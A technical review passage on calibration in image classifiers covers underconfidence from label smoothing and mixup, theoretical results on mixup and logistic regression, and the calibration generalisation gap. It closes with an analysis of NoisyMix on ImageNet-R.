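Unusually, the newer networks' ECE fell along with their accuracy as image corruption grew stronger. Underconfidence explains this, as it does for the mixup networks in the AugMix tests. An underconfident network's accuracy is higher than its confidence, and corruption usually lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so the gap between them narrows.

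An imaginary two-class network gives every image in a set the same confidence. A temperature of about 0.67 corrects it on clean images.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Confidence after scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 77% | 9 points | 86% | 0 points |
| Mildly corrupted | 76% | 71% | 5 points | 79% | 3 points |
| Badly corrupted | 55% | 58% | 3 points | 62% | 7 points |

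Without temperature scaling, ECE falls from row to row, although the network has learned nothing about corrupted images. Scaling corrects calibration on clean images but worsens it on the most corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues saw this with EVA, where temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth of five corruption strengths and by 3.4 points at the fifth.

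Real changes in the data had a similar effect. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs collected in the same way as the original, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the three newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older ones. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them.

Only part of the newer networks' robustness comes from starting out underconfident. The gap between their confidence and accuracy also changed less than it did in the older networks, and they still had lower ECE under severe shifts after temperature scaling.

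### Where the underconfidence comes from

Hekler and colleagues say the underconfidence could come from architecture, from the scale and variety of the pretraining data, or from training methods such as augmentation and regularisation. They did not try to separate these factors, because that would require training many large networks. No experiment isolates the cause in ConvNeXt, BEiT or EVA.

Soft labels are the obvious candidate explanation for ConvNeXt's lack of overconfidence. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that ConvNeXt was trained on ImageNet with mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and label smoothing, and that the same settings were used for pretraining on ImageNet-22K, a collection of about 14 million images. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022), which reuses the original ConvNeXt code, lists fine-tuning settings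 that drop mixup and CutMix but keep label smoothing at 10%. The ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested had been both pretrained and fine-tuned, so it probably learned from mixed labels during pretraining and from smoothed labels throughout.

A rough calculation shows how much smoothing alone could do. Suppose that a class has true probability $q$ for images of some kind. With 10% smoothing over 1,000 classes, the average label for that class is

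$$0.9\,q + \frac{0.1}{1000},$$

and a network that minimises its expected loss predicts this value instead of $q$. If such a network is right 86.2% of the time, its average confidence is $0.9 \times 86.2\% + 0.01\%$, or about 77.6%. It would be underconfident by 8.6 points, and ConvNeXt's measured ECE was 9.4%. The calculation ignores overfitting, which would push confidence up, and any lasting effect of mixup, which would push it down. The close match may be partly luck, but it does mean that nothing about ConvNeXt's size or architecture is needed to explain most of the gap.

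Experiments on other networks support this account. In the study by Minderer and colleagues, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family trained with label smoothing and the only one that was strongly underconfident. Its ECE fell on corrupted images, as Hekler and colleagues later saw in newer networks. Minderer and colleagues then trained EfficientNets that differed only in the amount of label smoothing, and found that more smoothing lowered confidence. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how corrupted the test images were. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. ResNets behaved similarly.

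Soft labels may also explain why BEiT and EVA are not overconfident, but the evidence is weaker. Hekler and colleagues report that these networks were pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images, but not whether their labels were mixed or smoothed.

### Medical images reverse the pattern

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (ViT and BEiT) on four medical datasets. The smallest had 780 breast ultrasound images and the largest had about 109,000 retinal scans. The other two contained chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. On all four datasets, the convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Minderer and colleagues' suggestion about architecture.

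The unusual response to corruption also disappeared. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with the error rate in all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the behaviour on ImageNet came from how the networks were trained, especially from pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than from their architecture.

Soft labels may also explain the difference. The description of the medical fine-tuning covers the number of epochs, the learning rates and how the final layers combine features, but doesn't mention mixup or label smoothing. If the medical labels were hard, fine-tuning on a small dataset could have removed ConvNeXt's underconfidence. Either way, a network with the same architecture and initial weights behaved differently after a different final stage of training.

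### Starting from scratch or from a pretrained network

For a larger comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic changes between training and test data. In five tasks, the shifted test images came from a new source, such as another hospital's microscope slides, a different mammography scanner or wildlife cameras in other places. In two, they showed different subgroups of the same classes, and in the last, they were other types of image, such as sketches and clip art. Some networks started from random weights and others from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which are large networks pretrained on very broad data.

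On both ordinary and shifted test images, the fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. On the shifted images, this held even after one of the strongest correction methods in the study had adjusted the confidence of the networks trained from scratch.

Among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, much as Guo and colleagues had found. The training sets were small by current standards: two had fewer than 40,000 images, and the largest listed had about 272,000. The networks also differed in architecture, so the trend doesn't reflect size alone. Roschewitz and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with ViT-B, one of their larger designs. They trained it from scratch and also fine-tuned a DINOv2 model of the same design. The pretrained model was better calibrated, which they attribute to pretraining because both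 models had the same capacity.

In the BiT results, by contrast, additional pretraining made no consistent difference. This may be because even the least pretrained BiT network had learned from 1.3 million images, while a ViT trained from scratch on 40,000 has only those to learn from. Pretraining may help calibration a great deal when the final dataset is small and very little when it is already large, though neither study tests this directly.

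Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary test images, which fits the account of underconfidence above. They combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, a loss term that rewards spreading probability over several classes. Before any later correction, this combination gave networks trained from scratch the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets. On two collections of photographs, it halved the ECE of ordinary training. After correction, no training loss was consistently better than the usual one.

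### The same network with repeated or fresh data

Comparisons between model families change too many things at once to isolate the effect of capacity. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) kept the network the same and changed the data. They trained a small ViT to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, which contains millions of artificial images resembling those in CIFAR-10. One run used the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs, while the other used 10,000 new images in each epoch, for a total of a million images seen once each. Neither run used augmentation.

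For the first few hundred batches, the two runs had similar test ECEs. Then the network trained on repeated images began to fit them almost perfectly. Its test error continued to fall, but it became overconfident, and its test ECE rose until it was close to its test error. The network trained on fresh images stayed well calibrated until the end of training.

Fresh images also make a network more accurate, and higher accuracy alone could lower ECE. Carrell and colleagues therefore measured the second network at earlier points in its training, when its test error was still high. Its ECE was at or below about 5% across a wide range of error rates. They also repeated the first run with fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Test error was higher with smaller sets, and ECE rose roughly in line with it.

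This result is better evidence about capacity than any comparison of large and small networks, because the number of parameters stayed the same. The same ViT was overconfident when it had enough capacity to fit all its training images, but well calibrated when it kept receiving new ones. The images were artificial and the main task had only two classes, but versions with ten classes gave similar results.

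Language models are an extreme case, because developers usually train them on most of their text only about once. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, which have had only their initial training on text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made no significant difference. Many models with further training to follow instructions were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, image classifiers differ because their developers often keep training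 as long as accuracy improves, while developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises. They did not compare one pass over the data with many, so their findings are consistent with Carrell and colleagues' result but do not confirm it.

Size alone therefore predicts little about overconfidence. The effect of capacity also depends on the data and training. Capacity can lead to overconfidence when a network is able to fit all its training examples and keeps training on them with hard labels.

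## Augmentation as regularisation (2021 and 2022)

If overconfidence depends on how much capacity a network has relative to its data, augmentation should help most when data are scarce. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for mixup in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*. (The first author is not the Zhang who introduced mixup.) Their proof uses a classifier simple enough to work through by hand.

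### Two classes and a noisy estimate

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to class $+1$ or class $-1$ with equal probability. The input is $\theta$ plus noise in class $+1$ and $-\theta$ plus noise in class $-1$, and the noise in each number is independent and Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For an input $x$, the correct log-odds of class $+1$ (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of class $-1$) are $2\theta^\top x/\sigma^2$, where $\theta^\top x$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $\theta$ and $x$.

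The classifier has to estimate $\theta$ from $n$ training examples. It flips the sign of the inputs from class $-1$ and takes the average,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i,$$

then reports log-odds of $2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2$. Each number in $\hat\theta$ is right on average but has noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Over $d$ numbers this noise adds up, making the estimate too long:

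$$\|\hat\theta\|^2 \approx \|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}, \qquad \hat\theta^\top\theta \approx \|\theta\|^2.$$

On new inputs, the score $v = \hat\theta^\top x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta^\top\theta$ for one class and $-\hat\theta^\top\theta$ for the other, and with variance $\sigma^2\|\hat\theta\|^2$ for both. If two equally common classes have means $\pm m$ and variance $V$, Bayes' rule gives log-odds of $2mv/V$. The correct log-odds for an input with score $v$ are therefore

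$$\frac{2v}{\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{\hat\theta^\top\theta}{\|\hat\theta\|^2} \approx \frac{2v}{\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\|\theta\|^2 + \sigma^2 d/n}.$$

The classifier outputs log-odds of $2v/\sigma^2$, which are too large by a factor that grows with $d/n$. When $\|\theta\|^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, the correct log-odds are half the output if there is one parameter per example, and 0.99 times the output if there are 100 examples per parameter. This overconfidence comes from noise in the estimate, which spreads out the scores of new inputs without helping to tell the classes apart. It doesn't come from minimising a loss, unlike the growth of margins in long training runs.

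### Mixup as a fixed correction

With mixup, the classifier averages the products of blended inputs and blended labels. For a mixing proportion $\lambda$, an example's own input and label appear together with weight $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$, which equals $1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. The remaining terms pair one example's input with another's label, and they nearly cancel when the classes are balanced. So

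$$\hat\theta_{\text{mix}} \approx \bigl(1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)]\bigr)\,\hat\theta.$$

The factor is $(1+\alpha)/(1+2\alpha)$, which falls from 1 without mixup towards $1/2$ with very strong mixup. When $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the factor is $2/3$.

The table shows the effect on an input to which the ordinary classifier assigns log-odds of 4, or a confidence of 98.2%. Mixup with $\alpha = 1$ lowers that confidence to 93.5% regardless of the amount of data. Negative numbers mean underconfidence, and $\|\theta\|^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$ as before.

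| Parameters per example | Correct probability | Overconfidence without mixup | Overconfidence with mixup | Best temperature without mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.1% | 0.1 points | −4.6 points | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 0.8 points | −3.9 points | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.5% | 4.7 points | 0 points | 1.5 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 10.1 points | 5.4 points | 2 |
| 3 | 73.1% | 25.1 points | 20.4 points | 4 |

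Zhang and colleagues prove three results of this kind for large $d$ and $n$. Their Theorem 3.1 covers values of $d/n$ between two positive constants. If $\theta$ is not too long, some choice of mixing distribution then gives, with high probability,

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{mix}} < \text{ECE}.$$

The inequality reverses when $d/n$ is close enough to zero, for any fixed mixing distribution (Theorem 3.2). The ordinary classifier's ECE then shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/n$, while mixup still lowers confidence by the same amount.

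Theorem 3.3 concerns the first small dose of mixup. If the classes are far enough apart and $d/n$ approaches a positive constant, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\text{ECE}_{\text{mix}}\Big|_{\alpha \to 0^+} < 0,$$

and the derivative becomes more negative as that constant grows. The proof gives a slightly surprising reason. While a classifier is overconfident, the benefit of a tiny reduction in its scores doesn't depend on how overconfident it is, only on how strongly its probabilities respond. When the classes are far apart, most scores are so large that shrinking them hardly changes the probabilities. Extra noise spreads the scores and puts more of them in the range where shrinking matters.

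### Shrinking the scores removes no feature

$\hat\theta_{\text{mix}}$ points in the same direction as $\hat\theta$, up to a small error. The classifier therefore predicts the same classes with and without mixup, and mixup with $\alpha = 1$ has the same effect as a temperature of 1.5. Temperature scaling could do at least as well, because it fits the temperature to the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixup may still be useful when data are scarce, where corrections fitted after training are less common.

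They also prove that mixup can lower ECE when the test classes have centres at $\pm\theta'$ instead of $\pm\theta$, as long as the shift doesn't move them much further apart along the original direction. This is not evidence that mixup removes source-specific features, as a small example shows. Suppose each input has two numbers, an animal's shape and the amount of grass behind it. In the training source both are equally informative, with $\theta = (1, 1)$ and $\sigma = 1$, and there is enough data to estimate $\theta$ almost exactly. In the new source the amount of grass is unrelated to the class, so $\theta' = (1, 0)$.

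In the new source, the classifier's accuracy falls from 92% to 76%, and its log-odds are twice as large as they should be. With mixup at $\alpha = 1$, they are only a third too large, so calibration improves. But mixup doesn't reduce the reliance on grass that causes the overconfidence. The classifier still gives grass as much weight as shape, and its accuracy is still 76%. A classifier that ignored grass would be calibrated and 84% accurate in both sources.

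Pseudo-labelling is another case where mixup corrects overconfidence regardless of its source. A classifier trained on labelled examples assigns labels to unlabelled ones, and a final classifier learns from both. Zhang and colleagues found that pseudo-labelling lowered the ECE of ResNets in two experiments and raised it in two others, and that adding mixup improved calibration in all four. Their theory suggests that pseudo-labels can worsen calibration when labelled data are already plentiful. In the two-class model, this happens because treating every pseudo-label as certain makes the average of the signed inputs too long, by about 17% when $\|\theta\| = \sigma = 1$, even with unlimited unlabelled data, and mixup shortens that average.

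### Wider and deeper networks on CIFAR

Zhang and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied width from 10 to 3,000 units per layer in networks with eight hidden layers, and they varied depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers. The depth experiments used 400 units per layer with crops and flips and 80 without. Mixup with $\alpha = 1$ consistently lowered the ECE of the larger networks but sometimes raised that of the smaller ones.

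The pattern loosely agrees with the theorems. Even with 10 units per layer, a network has about 32,000 parameters, because each unit in the first layer has a weight for each of the 3,072 pixel values. That is 0.6 parameters per CIFAR-10 training image, and the widest network has about 1,400 per image. None of the networks in the width experiment has a ratio close to zero, where mixup must do harm according to the theorem. More likely, the smallest networks couldn't fit their training data and so had little overconfidence for mixup to remove. ECE measures the size of miscalibration but not its direction, so the reported curves can't confirm that mixup made these networks underconfident.

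The two-class model also implies that a given strength of mixup should divide the best temperature by the same number on every dataset. For $\alpha = 0.3$, which Pinto and colleagues used for ordinary mixup, that number is 1.23. In their Wide ResNets, mixup divided the best temperature by 1.22 on CIFAR-100 but by 1.81 on CIFAR-10. The model explains why a regulariser can help or harm, but it doesn't reliably predict how much a deep network's confidence will change.

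### Overconfidence in logistic regression

Since Zhang and colleagues' classifier averages its examples instead of minimising a loss, one might suspect that its overconfidence is peculiar to that method. Bai and colleagues, however, had already found overconfidence proportional to $d/n$ in logistic regression, which minimises the NLL. Their formula separates two causes. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\hat w$ the learned ones and $c$ the cosine of the angle between them. Among inputs to which the classifier gives class $+1$ a probability $q$, the share that really belong to that class is

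$$\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[ S\!\left( c\,\frac{\|w^*\|}{\|\hat w\|}\, S^{-1}(q) + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\,\|w^*\|\, Z \right) \right], \qquad S(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The term with $S^{-1}(q)$ is the classifier's own score, reduced if the learned weights are too long or point the wrong way. The term with $Z$ stands for information in the input that the learned weights miss. It averages to zero, but the curve $S$ flattens at high scores, so averaging over it pulls the probability towards one half.

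Suppose the learned and true weights both have length 1 but lie 26 degrees apart, so that $c = 0.9$. Then only about 77% of the predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. A classifier can therefore be overconfident even when its weights have the right length. If their direction is wrong, they must be shorter than the true weights for the classifier to be calibrated.

In simulations with 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 examples, measured overconfidence rose with $d/n$ and matched the theory closely. Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, once with the real labels and once with artificial ones. The artificial labels were drawn at random from a fitted logistic model, so the classifier had exactly the right form for them. It was overconfident both times, and more so with the artificial labels, so an unsuitable model is not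 the only possible cause of overconfidence.

They also prove that overconfidence is not inevitable. It occurs at every confidence level if the curve that turns scores into probabilities is symmetric and bends downwards for all positive scores, as the logistic curve does. A specially designed wavy curve produced underconfidence, but only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

### Choosing the amount of regularisation

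Berta and colleagues (2025) studied a more general two-class model, in which the noise can differ in size across an input's numbers and need not be independent. They showed that multiplying any weight vector positively aligned with the true one by a suitable number makes it perfectly calibrated. In Zhang and colleagues' version, that number is $\hat\theta^\top\theta/\|\hat\theta\|^2$, the same ratio as above. Temperature scaling with the right temperature therefore removes all calibration error in this model.

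They then added weight decay to logistic regression and looked for the best strength. Calibration error and refinement error (the loss that remains after the best adjustment of the probabilities) were generally lowest at different strengths. In one case, with two examples per parameter and a best possible error rate of 10%, choosing the strength that minimised refinement error and then correcting the confidence gave a test loss 2% lower than choosing the strength with the lowest uncorrected loss. In other settings, the improvement reached 25%.

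The order of the two minima depended on the features. If most features were about equally informative, calibration was usually best at stronger regularisation than refinement, which Berta and colleagues compare to the usual situation in computer vision. If a few good features were hidden among many poor ones, refinement needed the stronger regularisation. If augmentation acts like weight decay, researchers who tune it for accuracy on photographs should expect some overconfidence to remain, and removing it with a temperature takes less effort than adding more augmentation.

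### Overfitting can damage the direction as well

So far, regularisation looks like an awkward substitute for temperature scaling, partly because mixup in the two-class model changes only the length of the weight vector, as temperature scaling does. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, overfitting also harms the vector's direction.

The paper includes a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, of which only 100 help to predict the label. The labels are partly random, so no classifier can predict them all on new data, but with this many features a classifier can fit every training label. Test loss and test error were close to their best possible values when training stopped at the right time, and both rose once the classifier fitted the training set. In theory too, for a broad class of such problems, early stopping gets close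 to the best possible error with a number of examples that grows polynomially, whereas any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many.

No temperature can recover the lost accuracy, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the predictions. The paper also measures calibration error more strictly than ECE does, as

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p(x) - P(y = 1 \mid x))^2\bigr],$$

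where $p(x)$ is the predicted probability for input $x$. This is zero only if the classifier gives the right probability for every input. A classifier with badly aligned weights could have an ECE of zero after temperature scaling and still fail this test.

The paper proves that early stopping resembles weight decay for logistic regression and similar problems. Each stage of training has a matching strength of weight decay, for which the two weight vectors differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. These limits are loose, but they support the idea that whatever keeps a classifier from fitting noisy labels may improve more than its average confidence. The theorem requires knowing the true weights to choose the stopping time, and the paper doesn't study augmentation.

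### When classes overlap

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) makes the strongest theoretical case for mixup over temperature scaling. Its setting has many classes, some of which overlap, so the same input could belong to more than one class. The network fits every training label with high confidence, and its scores change little near each training example.

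In an extreme case, 1,000 classes overlap completely in pairs, so the correct prediction is always 50% for each class in a pair. A network that has memorised its training set gives nearly 100% to the label of a nearby training example and gives the other 999 classes equal scores. It is right half the time, so the best temperature lowers its confidence to 50%. But temperature scaling can't separate classes with equal scores, so it spreads the other 50% evenly over the 999 classes. The second class in the pair then gets a probability of 0.05% instead of 50%.

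In general, Chidambaram and Ge prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(1 - a - \frac{1}{k}\right)\log k,$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $a$ is a separation parameter that is 0 for complete overlap and 1 for none. This holds even if one chooses the temperature using the true probabilities. When the overlap is substantial, the result is asymptotically no better than a random guess among all the classes.

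Their modified mixup avoids the problem. Near a point where two classes overlap, it blends examples of both, so the network has to give both a substantial probability. The divergence then stays below a constant regardless of the number of classes or how much they overlap. To prove this, Chidambaram and Ge blend $D + 1$ examples at a time, where $D$ is the number of values in each input, and they only blend examples that are fairly close together. For photographs, that would mean blending thousands of images at a time. They conjecture that blending two is enough for real networks.

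This result applies to the full list of predicted probabilities, not just confidence. In the example with 1,000 classes, the temperature-scaled network is 50% confident and 50% accurate, so its ECE is zero. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect a lower ECE from mixup than from temperature scaling. In Wang and colleagues' comparisons on ordinary image datasets, mixup usually had the slightly higher ECE after scaling.

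Mixup seems to have a much larger advantage in the paper's experiments. Chidambaram and Ge trained a 50-layer ResNeXt on two overlapping Gaussian classes with 300 numbers per input. The table gives the NLL on test data. The distance between the two classes determines the ideal accuracies.

| Accuracy of an ideal classifier | Ordinary training with temperature scaling | Mixup | Blends of five examples |
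|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 67% | 3.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 53% | 4.30 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

But a well-chosen temperature could not have produced the two highest numbers. As the temperature rises, a two-class network's predictions approach 50% for each class, which gives an NLL of 0.69. The fitted temperatures must have been far too low. The results on photographs have the same problem. On CIFAR-100 without added label noise, the NLL was 5.50 after temperature scaling, but assigning every class a probability of 1% would have given 4.61.

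A numerical fault in fitting the temperature may be responsible. Chidambaram and Ge followed the implementation of Guo and colleagues. Berta and colleagues later found that this and other common implementations could be improved, partly because some choose poor step sizes. Whatever the cause, these experiments compare mixup with a badly fitted temperature. The theorem still shows that training can teach a network which classes are plausible for an ambiguous input, information that no single temperature can add.

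### Calibration on training data and on test data

Carrell and colleagues offer a more general account, which in principle covers every form of augmentation. They start from an inequality that is always true:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|.$$

They then make two empirical claims about networks trained with the usual loss:

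$$\text{ECE}_{\text{train}} \approx 0, \qquad \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr| \le \bigl|\text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}}\bigr|.$$

Together, these two claims mean that a network's test ECE is at most about as large as its generalisation gap. Carrell and colleagues state both claims informally, for "most" settings, and say they don't know exactly where the claims hold.

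In the earlier example, every margin had the same size and confidence settled at the training accuracy. Training real networks also tends to remove overconfidence on the training set, because when a network is overconfident there, slightly smaller scores would lower the loss. Networks are usually no more confident on test images than on training images, so their average overconfidence on test images is at most about the generalisation gap.

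Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-5m, a dataset of images sampled from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled by a large classifier. Carrell and colleagues used it to compare a small ViT trained on repeated images with the same network trained on fresh ones. The network trained on repeated images was still well calibrated after 608 batches. By batch 992 it made most predictions with at least 90% confidence, and by batch 4,032 its training error and training ECE were close to zero.

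They repeated the measurements with MLP-Mixer and several convolutional networks, including ResNets, DenseNet and AlexNet. Throughout training, the difference between test and training ECE stayed below the generalisation gap and grew roughly in line with it. The same held with ten classes and 25,000 training images. If training never stopped, the test ECE of a network that fits its training data perfectly would eventually equal its test error.

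Carrell and colleagues suggest that heavy augmentation should improve calibration, since it usually narrows the generalisation gap. Their experiments don't test this, because they trained without augmentation so that some networks would fit their training sets easily.

Results from other studies suggest that the prediction is correct in direction but is a poor guide to size, because a lower limit on ECE allows better calibration without guaranteeing it. In Rahaman and Thiery's runs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, standard augmentation raised test accuracy by 14 points. Measured ECE fell by less than three points, although the limit fell by 14 if the networks fitted their training images perfectly both with and without augmentation.

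Augmentation can narrow the gap between training and test accuracy by making training images harder to fit, by improving accuracy on test images, or both. Carrell and colleagues treat these effects alike. However, only harder training images should lower confidence, while higher test accuracy can reduce overconfidence even if confidence rises. The latter seems to have happened in Rahaman and Thiery's runs, and in Qin and colleagues' runs with hard labels on corrupted images.

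### Soft labels break the training-set claim

A network trained on soft labels can be badly calibrated on its own training images. With 10% label smoothing, a network that fits its labels exactly gives the true class a probability of 90% on every training image. It classifies all of them correctly, so its training ECE is 10%. Similarly, a network trained with mixup may match the label proportions on blended images and still be underconfident on the original images.

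In Thulasidasan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, test ECE was about twice the test error with label smoothing, and two and a half times with mixup at $\alpha = 1$. Networks normally make fewer mistakes on training images than on test images, so the generalisation gap is normally no larger than the test error. Both ECEs were therefore almost certainly above the supposed limit. The claim about the difference between training and test ECE may still hold. If the label-smoothed network's training ECE was 10%, its test ECE of 8.9% was only 1.1 points lower.

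Carrell and colleagues' decomposition helps separate the effects of regularisation and soft labels, although they did not study soft labels. Regularisation with hard labels can reduce overconfidence towards zero by closing the gap. Soft labels change the confidence that training aims for, and can make a network underconfident even if the gap is already small.

The training-set claim has other limits. Morosini and colleagues (2026) tracked a small network on CIFAR-10 and found that its training ECE rose before it fell, so calibration on the training set may be better at the end of training than partway through. When they trained with squared error instead of the usual loss, training ECE rose and stayed high because the network was systematically underconfident.

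They also tested the two extra terms of their CalMO loss separately. On its own, the term that resembles AugMix's, which leaves the labels hard, lowered average test ECE by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points with three of four optimisers and barely changed it with the fourth. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points with the same three. The fall in ECE was clearly larger than the variation between runs only with AdamW, where it also exceeded the rise in accuracy (2.2 points compared with 1.7). With the other two, the gain in accuracy was large enough to account for the whole fall in ECE.

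## Whether augmentation washes out source-specific features (2022 onwards)

Regularisation and soft labels can both reduce overconfidence without changing which features a network uses. Erichson and colleagues propose, in an appendix on calibration, that augmentation does change them. They write that high capacity lets networks learn "highly-specific features that overfit to the source dataset", and cite Guo and colleagues' finding that calibration error grows with width. They believe their own method, NoisyMix, gives well-calibrated networks because it washes out features that are "highly task specific".

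Task-specific and source-specific features are different. A cow's shape is specific to the task of recognising cows, but it is useful in any collection of photographs, so losing it would do no good. The idea that augmentation helps by washing out features makes sense only for source-specific features, such as grass in a dataset where nearly every cow stands on grass.

### The parts of NoisyMix

NoisyMix blends pairs of examples, either at the input or in a hidden layer, as Manifold Mixup does. It then adds random noise. If $x$ and $x'$ are two images, or the network's internal representations of them, the result is

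$$(\mathbf{1} + \sigma_1 \xi^{\text{mult}}) \odot \bigl(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) x'\bigr) + \sigma_2\, \xi^{\text{add}},$$

where $\xi^{\text{mult}}$ and $\xi^{\text{add}}$ are random and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ set the amount of noise. The labels are blended in the same proportion, so they are soft. NoisyMix also makes an AugMix copy of every image. An extra loss term compares the network's predictions for a blend of two original images with its predictions for the same blend of their AugMix copies, and penalises any difference.

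This combination could lower confidence through the soft labels, the extra loss term, ordinary regularisation or a change in features. The paper's theory shows that, for small amounts of mixing and noise, a low NoisyMix loss implies a low loss even under the most harmful small changes to the training images. This smoothness result applies equally to genuine and source-specific features, so it doesn't single out a change in features as the cause.

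Erichson and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately for accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a Wide ResNet scored 47.4% with ordinary training, 58.7% with feature mixing and noise, 64.0% with AugMix's image changes, and 71.9% with the full method. They give no such breakdown for calibration.

### Photographs replaced by cartoons and origami

The calibration results come from ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 cartoons, graffiti, origami and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. It is a good test of the hypothesis because many textures and backgrounds that help classify ImageNet photographs are missing or different in the renditions. All the networks in the table are 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet.

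The last column gives the area under the response rate accuracy curve (AURRA). This is the network's accuracy when it answers only the images on which it is most confident, averaged over all possible shares of images answered. A network scores well if it is accurate and its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-R RMS calibration error | ImageNet-R AURRA |
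|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 36.2% | 19.7% | 64.6% |
| AutoAugment | 77.6% | 39.0% | 19.9% | 67.6% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 39.6% | 17.5% | 68.6% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 74.9% | 41.5% | 16.2% | 69.7% |
| Puzzle Mix | 78.7% | 39.5% | 15.8% | 68.8% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 41.0% | 14.5% | 70.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 34.8% | 13.6% | 63.2% |
| Adversarial training | 63.9% | 38.9% | 8.9% | 68.8% |
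| Manifold Mixup | 76.7% | 39.7% | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| NoisyMix | 77.6% | 45.7% | 3.9% | 74.8% |

NoisyMix had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the RMS calibration error, so NoisyMix's average confidence was between 42% and 50%, and the ordinary network's was at most 56%. If the ordinary network was close to that limit, the 9.5-point gain in accuracy accounts for roughly half of the reduction in this gap, and lower confidence accounts for the rest.

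The other rows fit the washing-out idea less well. AutoAugment adds a lot of variety to the training images and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it didn't reduce calibration error, so variety alone is evidently not enough.

Of the methods in the table, Stylized ImageNet is the one most deliberately designed to wash out source-specific features. It repaints the training images in the styles of artworks, which replaces their textures and keeps their shapes. It raised accuracy by 5.3 points and reduced calibration error by 3.5, while AugMix raised accuracy by 4.8 points and reduced calibration error by 5.2. Stylized ImageNet's effect on calibration is smaller than one would expect, since texture is one of the main differences between a photograph and a cartoon. Neither method mixes labels, so the lower calibration error doesn't depend on soft labels, but higher accuracy could explain nearly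 all of it.

Manifold Mixup is the hardest case for the hypothesis. Its accuracy and AURRA were almost the same as those of AutoAugment and ordinary mixup, but its calibration error was 5.0%, compared with 19.9% and 17.5%. Similar AURRA at similar accuracy means that the three networks' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. They differed mainly in how high that confidence was. Across all ten networks, AURRA is between 28 and 30 points above accuracy, whatever the calibration error. Shrinking a network's scores, which is the rival explanation, would produce this pattern, whereas a network that had stopped relying on misleading features should also make fewer mistakes.

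The CutMix results support the same conclusion. CutMix lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.4 points but reduced calibration error by 6.1 points, presumably because its soft labels lowered confidence.

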